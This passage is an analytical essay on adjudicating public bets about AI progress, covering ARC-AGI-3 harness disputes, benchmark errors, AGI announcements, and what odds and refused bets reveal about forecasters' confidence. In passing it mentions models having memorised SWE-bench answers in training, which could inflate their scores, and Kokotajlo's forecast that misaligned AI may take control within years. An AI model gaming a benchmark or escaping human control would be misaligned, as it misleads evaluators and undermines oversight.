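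Caplan also assumes that people who expect the world to end would want to enjoy themselves. Many of them would rather try to prevent it, and may not need more money to do so. One person who responded to the borrowing argument had taken a six-figure pay cut in 2022 to work on reducing the risk from AI, and had also started spending more. The pay cut was a large financial sacrifice for a belief, though not a bet or a loan. Caplan's challenge works best against someone who is nearly certain of doom within a few years, has good credit and cares mostly about personal consumption.

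Cash collateral protects the optimist but removes the pessimist's reason to bet. If Colbourn put €20,000 in escrow to guarantee Grilo's repayment, he would be tying up that money to raise €10,000 for PauseAI. He could do better by donating €10,000 of his own and keeping the rest. Without collateral, the optimist has to trust someone who sees little reason to save for 2028. A house would be better security than cash because the owner can keep using it, but Colbourn had heard that a court probably would not enforce such a contract.

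The donor who gave $5,000 in 2025 used a written deed and split the repayment into $3,125 due in July 2026 and $4,375 due in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation. If Colbourn missed the first payment, the donor would know 18 months before the larger one was due.

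## Declaring a result: which system, which test conditions, whose word

These payment terms depend on somebody declaring a winner. The bettors can do it themselves if they agree. Otherwise, an adjudicator has to apply the bet's terms to whatever evidence exists. It helps to settle the questions below in order, because the early ones are mostly about wording and the adjudicator can often answer them before knowing which side the answer favours.

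In an invented example, Ruth bets Omar $1,000 at even odds in April 2026 that "an AI scores at least 80% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026". They write down no other terms.

*ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which a system must explore, work out the goal and plan its moves without instructions. The score depends on how many actions the system needs compared with human players.

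On 3 September 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, and ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, published the model's results the same day. It had tested the model with two harnesses, which are software that gives a model its task and manages its memory and tools. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model write notes and carry them forward. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The table gives the scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

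| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Ruth wins the bet on all six adapter runs and loses it on all six Standard runs, so the outcome depends only on the harness, which she and Omar never mentioned.

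### Which version of the terms applies

An adjudicator should start by collecting the original wording and every change that both sides accepted. Scott Alexander retracted a claim of victory that relied partly on replacing people with robots, a change his opponent denied agreeing to. Kapor and Kurzweil's bet doesn't say how many trials a machine must pass. Gaps like this should be filled before anyone runs the test.

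The test changed while Ruth and Omar's terms stayed the same. In the spring, ARC Prize used one generic harness, which OpenAI objected to in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. With two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

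Omar can argue that in April, a score on ARC-AGI-3 meant a score on the official harness. The Standard harness continues that approach. ARC Prize still uses it to compare companies and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Ruth can answer that human players remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so a harness that erases the model's reasoning imposes a handicap she never accepted.

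Omar's argument is a little stronger because it relies on the most natural meaning of the words at the time of the bet. But the judge doesn't have to choose in September, because the deadline is almost four months away and a Standard score of 80% by then would give Ruth the win on either reading.

ARC Prize's *Results*, in a copy that runs to 20 November 2026, lists several newer models far above 80%, with GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list doesn't label scores by harness, but its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches the adapter result, so the newer scores may well come from the adapter too. The judge would need to look up each model's Standard score and should rule for Omar if none had reached 80% by 31 December.

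### Which system counts

A model can be available to the public, open to selected customers, or running only inside the company that built it. OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organizations on 3 September and promised it to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. It then abandoned the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. If only an internal model like that reached 80%, Omar might object that nobody could use it.

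He would probably lose the argument, because "an AI scores" requires only that the system exists and that someone has tested it. A doubter who wants to require a released product has to put that in the terms of the bet. This may not matter here, because OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents models that customers can use.

The judge also has to identify a single system. ARC Prize's list gives one score for "GPT-6.2" and puts two models, Astra and Sol, in brackets after the name. If the bet required a released model and only one of the two had been released, that entry would not be enough to settle it.

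### What help and cost the terms allow

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, after OpenAI's complaint in July, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general-purpose settings that any customer can use and that weren't developed for the test.

By that standard the Provider Adapter seems fair. Live Science describes it as proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that it uses documented features available to any developer. Both could be right, since anyone can pay to use OpenAI's features but a rival can't use them to run its own model.

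Other results are harder to count. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia. A judge would need to know whether Nvidia designed the harness for these games. On 29 July, a custom system called Tycho appeared in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* with 100.0% on the public games, at a cost of $2,986. On the loosest reading of "an AI scores", Ruth won five weeks before Astra came out. But ARC Prize does not verify community results by default, and developers can study the public games in advance.

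The bettors could also argue about cost. ARC Prize's testing policy limits spending to $10,000 per run on the semi-private games, the hidden set it uses for leading models. ARC Prize reports that the twelve Astra runs cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each. If the bet had required "official conditions", Omar could claim that none of the scores complied. The claim would be weak, because ARC Prize ran the tests itself and called both of the top scores state of the art. A judge should normally give an organization's decision about a particular result more weight than its general policy, unless the bettors made the spending limit one of their own terms.

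### Whether someone has to run the test

Ruth's wording requires a score, so somebody has to run the test. Marcus and Brundage's bet, by contrast, is about what AI *can* do.

A judge shouldn't make Omar pay on the basis of a forecast, even a sensible one, when the actual result is missing. ARC Prize's list gives Claude Sonnet 5.5 a score of 72.44% on ARC-AGI-3 but has no score for Claude Opus 5.5. Opus did better than Sonnet on the previous version of the benchmark, with 93.3% against 83.9%, so it might well pass 80% on this one.

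Predicting a model's score on one set of games from its score on another can go wrong, even within the same benchmark. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on ARC Prize's public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, although ARC Prize considers the public games harder and expects models to score higher on the semi-private ones.

A bettor can concede early based on a forecast, as Barnett did, because the money is his own, but a judge has to wait for the evidence the terms require.

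Running the test once also leaves some room for luck. ARC Prize reports a single run without averaging, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that when a model can't finish the test, the remaining tasks count as wrong. If a model got 79% and a server fault had left three tasks unfinished, Ruth would have good reason to ask for another run, and the terms should specify whether she can have one.

### Which date counts

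For a model already on sale, ARC Prize publishes a score within 30 days of finishing the test. The score from a test finished on 20 December could therefore appear as late as 19 January, after Ruth's deadline. Since she bet that an AI "scores" 80% by the end of the year, the date of the test matters more than the date of publication. For an unreleased model, ARC Prize has until 30 days after release to publish the score, which might be months after the test, so the bettors also need a date after which no new evidence counts.

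Published scores can also change. TNW reports that Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found changes in the score listed for a competitor, Claude Fable 5.1, on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. The score fell from 87.8% to 78%, then settled at 83%. A bet with an 80% threshold would have gone from won to lost to won again, although the model had not changed. TNW also found that Chollet gave Astra's Standard score as 66% in a post, while ARC Prize's table listed 62.7%. The judge should rely on the organization that ran the test and save a copy of the page.

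### Who may appeal

Only the bettors should be able to appeal. Traders in a prediction market about the bet may have more money at risk than the bettors, but they agreed to the market's rules, not the bet's. They can still send the judge evidence.

Bettors should have to base an appeal on a mistake of fact, a misreading of the terms or an interest that the judge failed to disclose. They also need someone to hear it, a role Tabarrok has in Caplan and Barnett's bet. ARC Prize has an independent panel of three academics, but the panel reviews testing policy and does not check every result, so Ruth and Omar could not count on it to hear their case.

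Appeals need a deadline, because ARC Prize can remove a score if it finds that a company manipulated the test, and its investigation might end long after Omar had paid. Two or three months is probably a fair compromise between catching errors and letting the winner spend the money.

### A clause for Ruth and Omar

The following wording would have prevented most of these arguments:

> Ruth wins if ARC Prize tests a single AI model on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games and publishes a score of at least 80%. ARC Prize must use the harness it uses on the day of this bet, finish the test by 31 December 2026 and publish the score by 31 January 2027. The model need not be on sale, and the cost of the run does not matter. If ARC Prize corrects or removes the score by 31 March 2027, that decision is final. If ARC Prize stops running the benchmark before any model reaches 80%, each side keeps its own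 money.

Ruth and Omar could not have named the Provider Adapter in April, but they could have worded the bet to allow for it. If the terms had included "any harness that ARC Prize adopts", Ruth would have won on 3 September. Omar would presumably have wanted better odds in return for agreeing to that wording.

They might also have reconsidered the 80% threshold. The score depends on efficiency as well as on completing games, so 80% is not the same as completing four games out of five. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, so a bet on AI reaching an ordinary person's level would have needed a lower threshold.

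### When the test itself is faulty

Even when a judge can answer all of these questions, the benchmark itself may have errors. In SWE-bench Verified, a model tries to fix real software faults, and automated tests check each fix. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the benchmark. The Decoder covered the audit in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

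That is about 82 faulty problems out of 500. If their tests rejected every honest solution, a perfect programmer would score about 84% and lose a bet that required 90%, while a model that had memorized the accepted answers might win it. Because faulty tests lower scores and memorization raises them, a judge cannot tell whether a given score is too high or too low.

FrontierMath had errors too, but Epoch AI corrected them in a June 2026 update, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems across the whole benchmark. The hardest tier, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, has 43 problems, down from 50 in the original.

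A correction to a test can decide a bet. Suppose the answer key is wrong for seven of 50 problems and a model solves 37 of the other 43. It scores 74% (37/50) on the original set and 86% (37/43) without the faulty problems. If the bet requires 80%, the judge has three options, and each gives a different result.

The judge can keep the original score. This is predictable and suits a bet about the published number, but it means the believer loses because of somebody else's mistake, and in a bet about ability that result is wrong.

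The judge can use the corrected set, in which case the believer wins. This is closer to the spirit of the bet if the benchmark's owner made the correction for reasons unrelated to the bet. A judge should be wary of a list of errors that a bettor compiled, because people look much harder for mistakes that cost them money.

The judge can also cancel the bet, in which case nobody pays. This favours whoever was likely to lose. At even odds with $1,000 on each side, someone with a 90% chance of winning expects to gain $800, and cancelling takes that away.

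The corrected set is usually the best choice. For example, Epoch published its FrontierMath corrections almost three months before Astra came out, so it could not have tailored them to Astra's answers. If no corrected set exists, the judge should keep the original score, unless the known errors are numerous enough to change the winner or nobody can repair the fault. In those cases, cancelling the bet makes sense. SWE-bench Verified probably can't be repaired, because better tests would not undo a model's earlier exposure to the answers.

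### Announcements that AGI has arrived

At the news conference for Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, and that "it might be about this model". He later said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted that "AGI has arrived" and that 400,000 GPUs, the chips Nvidia sells, were coming online next, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*.

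These statements would not win a bet that AGI would exist by the end of 2026, because claiming that AGI exists does not make it true. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. Both also lead companies that benefit when people believe the claim. Mike Knoop, another co-founder of ARC Prize, looked at the same model and wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

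Bettors can agree to let an announcement settle a bet. Christiano would accept a credible public announcement of an Olympiad gold, and one of Manifold's markets on Kapor and Kurzweil depends on what the Long Now Foundation announces. These terms work because they concern a defined achievement or name the body that must make the announcement.

A clause such as "OpenAI announces that it has built AGI" would still have to specify who can speak for the company and in what form. TNW wrote that OpenAI had "declared the AGI era", but according to the article in Entrepreneur, OpenAI itself never made the claim. Brockman is the company's president but said he was speaking personally, so each side of a bet could quote him.

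The AGI Society also compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence. These include Turing's imitation game, making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, holding down a job, and Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks, which Marcus brought up in his reply to Huang. The society concluded that there is no generally accepted test of AGI.

The comparison is a useful guide to the evidence, but an adjudicator can't use it to pick a test after the fact, because the list is long enough for each side to find a test that it wins. For the imitation game, the table also relies on evidence from earlier GPT models, which shows what OpenAI's models can do but is not a result for Astra. The society is careful about this elsewhere, pointing out that a different, internal model produced OpenAI's proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem on the motion of fluids,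 and that Astra only helped to verify it. If a bet requires one system to do everything, a judge should not combine the achievements of several.

### A checklist for adjudicators

1. Collect the original terms and every change that both sides accepted.
2. Decide whether restricted and internal systems count, and identify the exact model.
3. Write down the version of the test, the harness, the tools, the number of attempts and the spending limit before looking at any scores.
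4. Check whether the terms require a completed test or only the ability to pass one.
5. Settle which date counts, and save a copy of the source.
6. If the test has errors, work out whether they change the winner before considering cancellation.
7. Treat announcements as evidence, unless the terms make them decisive.
8. Send both bettors a draft ruling with reasons, and give them a fixed time to appeal.

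## What accepted and refused bets say about confidence

Before a bet is judged, people following it try to work out how sure each side is, usually from the odds or from someone's refusal to bet. Both are weaker evidence than they seem, and in several bets on AI the forecasters' own statements are more informative.

### Brundage's ten to one

Miles Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000 from Gary Marcus, so he needs a 91% chance of winning to break even. Even if he were 95% confident, he would expect to gain only $900 (0.95 × $2,000 − 0.05 × $20,000). At 85%, he would expect to lose $1,300.

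Marcus's acceptance shows only that he put Brundage's chance of winning below 91%. He probably put it far lower, since he has written that AI has solved approximately none of the ten tasks, but the bet alone doesn't show that. In the note where they warn readers about this, Marcus and Brundage attribute the odds to Brundage's "strong confidence" and call the bet a test of views he had already stated.

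Other forecasters were less confident than Brundage. A week after the announcement, forecasters on Metaculus gave him a 17% chance of winning. At those odds, a fair stake against Marcus's $2,000 would have been about $410, and Brundage was risking almost 50 times that. One reader who expected AI to be much smarter than the average human by 2027 still told Marcus that he had probably got a good deal.

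The bettors' pledge to donate their stakes whoever wins makes the bet less costly than it looks. If Brundage loses, his $20,000 goes to a charity that Marcus chooses instead of one he chooses himself. Suppose he thinks a dollar given to Marcus's charity does a fraction *k* as much good as a dollar given to his own. Losing then costs him the equivalent of $20,000 × (1 − *k*), and winning gains him $2,000 × (1 − *k*), because Marcus's money moves to the charity he prefers. His break-even probability is

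20,000(1 − *k*) / [20,000(1 − *k*) + 2,000(1 − *k*)] = 20/22

The factor 1 − *k* cancels, which leaves 91% again, so the pledge doesn't change how confident Brundage needs to be. But it does reduce his loss if he is wrong. If *k* is 0.8, he is in effect risking $4,000 to win $400. A person who can afford the loss may also accept a bet that loses money on average, if it serves some other purpose.

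### Why a bettor might offer generous odds

One reason to offer long odds is to find an opponent. Suppose someone is 95% sure of a claim and everyone else thinks it 80% likely. Nobody will bet against it at even odds. At 6 to 1, the believer risks $600 to win $100 and expects to gain $65, while an opponent expects to gain $40, so both have a reason to bet.

That probably does not explain Brundage's odds, because Marcus would very likely have accepted even odds from him. Marcus had already offered Elon Musk a bet on a similar list in 2022, apparently at even odds. Publicity is a better explanation. A 10-to-1 bet makes people notice how sure Brundage is, and the note presents it as a way to hold him to what he had said. Greg Colbourn gave a similar reason for accepting terms worse than those of a loan in his bet on human extinction.

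Even odds can obscure a bettor's confidence just as much. Bryan Caplan cited a base rate of at least 95% for technologies falling far short of their promises, yet he needed only a 50% chance of winning to break even on his bet with Matthew Barnett. If Caplan had put his own chance at 95%, he would have expected to gain $450 on a $500 stake and would have found any odds up to 19 to 1 acceptable. He had no reason to offer them, because Barnett was content with even odds. The 95% figure was also for technologies in general, and Caplan may have been less sure about this bet, which concerned six of his own midterms.

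Ray Kurzweil bet on the Turing test at even odds because Long Bets allows no others. If he had cared only about the size of the donation, he would have needed an 86% chance of winning to justify a 27-year bet, according to Jeff Kaufman's formula. That is almost as high as Brundage's 91%. But Kurzweil probably cared much more about having a public test, so his stake isn't evidence that he was that confident.

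Haggling also takes time, so two people betting a few hundred dollars may settle on even odds simply to avoid negotiating further.

### Marcus's offers to Elon Musk

In late May 2022, Musk told Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. The same week, Marcus drafted a $100,000 bet against that prediction. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had listed five tasks, and Musk would win if AI could do at least three. Four of them, on films, novels, bug-free code and mathematical proofs, reappear in Marcus's bet with Brundage. The fifth was to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.

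Vivek Wadhwa, who writes about technology, matched Marcus's stake within hours, and other experts brought the total to $500,000. Kevin Kelly offered to host the bet on Long Bets, alongside the one between Kapor and Kurzweil. Ben Goertzel, a longtime AGI researcher, said that passing the tests would show real progress, and the organizers of a large AI conference offered to hold a debate. Musk did not reply. Wadhwa and Marcus wrote that he should take the bet if he believed his forecast, and otherwise admit that his pronouncements were little more than hunches.

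Marcus tried again in April 2024, after Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet $1 million, and the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise it to $10 million. Marcus put the larger offer to Musk in an open letter, *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. He left out Musk's second forecast, that total "sentient compute" would exceed all humans within five years, because he did not understand it.

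Musk made a third forecast on 31 August 2026, and Marcus reported two days later that he had offered another $1 million and heard nothing.

| Musk's forecast | Offer | What would decide the bet |
|---|---|---|
| 2022: AGI, most likely by 2029 | $100,000, later $500,000 | Three of five listed tasks |
| 2024: AI smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025 | $1 million, later $10 million | No list of tasks in the open letter |
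| 2026: AI better than people at anything digital by the end of 2027 | $1 million | No test given in Marcus's post |

Only the first offer was close to a complete bet. It had a list of tasks and a required number of them, and Kelly's site could have supplied the missing parts, such as someone to settle disputes. Musk would have needed to negotiate what "smarter than any one human" or "anything digital" meant before accepting either of the later offers.

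### What Musk's silence can show

The simplest explanation of Musk's silence is that he did not believe his own forecasts, but he had other reasons to ignore the offers. Half a million dollars is, as Wadhwa and Marcus put it, "chump change" to someone who may be the richest person in the world. Losing would have embarrassed him, and even winning might have meant years of arguing with Marcus over whether a program was free of bugs.

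Bayes' rule gives an idea of how little an observer should conclude. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Musk would ignore 95% of such challenges if he believed his forecast and 99% if he did not. An observer who starts at 50–50 should then put the chance that he didn't believe it at

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95) = 51%

The second and third silences would add even less, because whatever made Musk ignore the first offer probably made him ignore the others.

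A refusal can be stronger evidence that someone doubts their stated views if that person often bets. Suppose they accept half of the reasonable offers that match their stated views when they believe those views, and a tenth when they don't. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, a refusal raises the probability that they don't believe their stated views from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or 64%, which is still far from proof.

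Musk also stayed silent when he may have had a good chance of winning. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that AI would manage more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements before 2030, which matches the three-of-five condition in the 2022 offer. Their estimate may have been too high, since Marcus thinks AI has done almost none of the four tasks the two bets share. But if they were right, Musk had passed up an excellent bet. In 2024 he passed up one that Marcus would now count as a loss for Musk. Because Musk answered neither offer, an observer can learn almost nothing from his silence about which forecast was sound.

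The structure of Long Bets could also have put off someone who sincerely agreed with the 2022 forecast. On Kaufman's assumptions, a bet running from mid-2022 to the end of 2029 is worthwhile as a donation only if the bettor has more than a 62% chance of winning, and "most likely" could mean less than that.

Musk's record is a better guide to how far to trust his forecasts than his refusals to bet. Marcus points out that the forecast Musk made in 2026 largely repeats his 2024 one, with the date moved from 2025 to 2027. He also argues that Musk's forecasts miss in a direction that helps his companies' share prices. Listeners should already discount a forecast that makes its author money whether or not it comes true, so a refusal to bet gives them little reason to discount it further.

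### An offer with seventeen conditions

In February 2026, the writer Freddie deBoer offered Scott Alexander a $5,000 bet that AI would not seriously disrupt the US economy within three years. DeBoer objects to taking claims about AI's future seriously at all and wants people to show what AI does now. He offered a bet about the future anyway, in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, because he thought it was the only way left to get scepticism a hearing. Alexander was an obvious choice because he has long promoted prediction markets and had put his name to a well-known forecast of very fast progress.

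Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* reproduces the terms. DeBoer would win only if all 17 conditions held on 14 February 2029, but most are extremely loose. For example, he could still win if unemployment reached 18%, the S&P 500 share index fell by 60%, and real output ended up 30% lower or 35% higher than at the start.

According to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), Alexander balked and proposed ten years instead. The digest is a brief second-hand account, but if it is right, the counter-offer is more useful than a plain refusal because it suggests that Alexander objected more to the deadline than to betting. That would fit someone who thinks severe disruption is likely within ten years but less than 50% likely within three.

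Traders on Manifold gave deBoer a 61% chance of winning on his original terms. Anyone who agreed with them should have declined Alexander's side at even odds, since they gave it only a 39% chance. For the bet to be fair by their estimate, deBoer would have had to risk about $1.56 for every dollar Alexander risked.

A 61% chance seems low for such wide limits. One failed condition is enough to lose the bet, so if the 17 conditions were independent and each had a 97% chance of holding, there would be about a 60% chance (0.97¹⁷) that all of them held. But these risks overlap a great deal, because a collapse that pushed unemployment above 18% would probably break several other conditions too.

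Much of the traders' doubt seems to have come from one condition, that no "occupational category" of the Bureau of Labor Statistics would lose half its jobs. If the term covers only the broadest groups, such as healthcare support, a loss of half in three years would be extraordinary. If it also covers narrow occupations, interpreters and translators could lose half their jobs while the rest of the economy carried on, and deBoer would owe $5,000. One trader put the risk from each of the other conditions at no more than one in a thousand. On that view, the market's price implied about a 38% chance that the jobs condition would fail. The price therefore depended partly on the meaning of "occupational category" and not only on expectations about AI.

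Two people in the discussion gave reasons for not betting that were unrelated to confidence. One, who had looked up the Bureau's job projections, doesn't make long-term bets. The other thought deBoer could lose on the jobs condition alone, but when a trader challenged him to bet on it, he answered that the conditions did not represent any meaningful outcome. An economy just inside deBoer's limits would be wildly abnormal, yet deBoer would still win. Without these explanations, a reader might have assumed that the two didn't bet because they were unsure of the result.

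### Few takers for a good bet

Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu made their 2022 offer to anyone who expected AGI soon, and *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* records only two takers. A reader later remarked that dozens or even hundreds of people on LessWrong had short timelines and must have seen the offer. He wondered whether the small number of takers reflected a difference between what people believed and what they talked about.

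Barnett, who was also surprised, had a more convincing explanation. He thought few readers had realized how easy some of the tests were, because finding out meant studying them in detail. A reader could believe that dangerous AI was close without knowing how a model would score on a particular set of programming problems.

The number of takers is also what we would expect if many readers believed in short timelines but few bothered to bet. If 100 readers were sincere and each had a 2% chance of reading the terms, liking them and sending money to a stranger, there would be two takers on average. Both takers won, so the readers who held back missed a profit. Caplan has also had very few takers for his end-of-the-world bet. He notes that nobody tried to make the same bet with him for nine years after Eliezer Yudkowsky did, even though Yudkowsky has what Caplan calls "legions of disciples". To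 take the bet, most of them would have had to believe that doom was fairly close, want the money now and trust themselves to repay it later. Many may have met only the first condition.

The LessWrong offer is also relevant to Alex Tabarrok's claim that the risk of losing money makes people think harder. Barnett and Besiroglu offered to risk up to $1,000, but Barnett did not check the seven conditions closely beforehand. The stake may have helped later, because he had a definite list to re-examine item by item once the evidence was against him. DeBoer risked five times as much and still left the word "category" undefined.

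These are only two cases, and both men might have been even less careful with nothing at stake. To learn how much money improves forecasts, researchers would have to give similar people the same questions, have only some of them stake money, and compare their accuracy. Public bets don't allow this comparison, because bettors choose their own questions and opponents.

### Stating a probability without a bet

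Forecasters can avoid much of this guesswork by publishing their probabilities. Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky did this without risking money when they forecast whether an AI would win Olympiad gold. Christiano gave 8% and Yudkowsky 16%. A bet without stated probabilities reveals much less. For example, the odds in the bet on an AI market crash suggest that one side puts the chance of a crash above about 17% and the other puts it below, but they don't show how far apart the two estimates are.

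In November 2026, Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo stated their odds on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Erdil is a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Kokotajlo is a researcher who helped create AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) describes their main disagreement as the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. He puts Erdil at around 20% and Kokotajlo above 50%.

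If Kokotajlo's figure is exactly 50%, any bet with a break-even probability between 20% and 50% for him would look profitable to both men. At 35%, he would risk $350 to win $650, and each man would expect to gain $150. However, a win might still matter less to Kokotajlo in a world transformed by AI, a problem that MacAskill and the other growth bettors also face.

An observer can already use these probabilities to compare the two men later. By the calculation used for Christiano and Yudkowsky, someone who had trusted both equally would give Kokotajlo 71% of their trust if the explosion happens (a factor of 0.5 / 0.2, or 2.5) and Erdil 62% if it doesn't (0.8 / 0.5, or 1.6). Neither result would strongly favor one man over the other, which fits Patel's report that the two did not consider the difference in their probabilities huge.

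But the men gave their numbers for slightly different events. Erdil himself gave 10–20% to a "software-only singularity" over the next three years. He meant a feedback loop in which better AI systems speed up AI research, with a fixed amount of computing power, until perhaps ten years of progress takes six months. Three years from the interview is November 2029, almost eleven months after the deadline in Patel's summary. An explosion that depended on building many more chips would count under Patel's wording but not Erdil's.

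Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027, but allowed that it might take until 2028 or 2029. After that, he thought progress would probably speed up a lot. To turn this into one probability, he would have to combine the chance of full automation by a given date with the chance that a large speed-up would follow soon enough. If he put those at 80% and 70%, for instance, the result would be 56%.

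A listener can also misstate a forecast that nobody has written down as the terms of a bet. Patel introduced Kokotajlo as someone who believed AI was likely to kill everyone within the next few years. Kokotajlo immediately corrected him, saying that unless the AI companies slow down substantially, people will probably lose control and misaligned AI systems will be in charge within a couple of years. A bet on that claim would need to specify what happens if the companies do slow down. The simplest rule would be that each side keeps its money.

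Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he told Patel that by the end of 2027 AI would be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and control robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. The first forecast is close to one of the ten tasks in Marcus and Brundage's bet, which has the same deadline. Someone who gives an intelligence explosion no more than a 20% chance can therefore still agree with Brundage about some of the tasks. A bet on either of Erdil's forecasts would also be much easier to judge than a bet on superintelligence.
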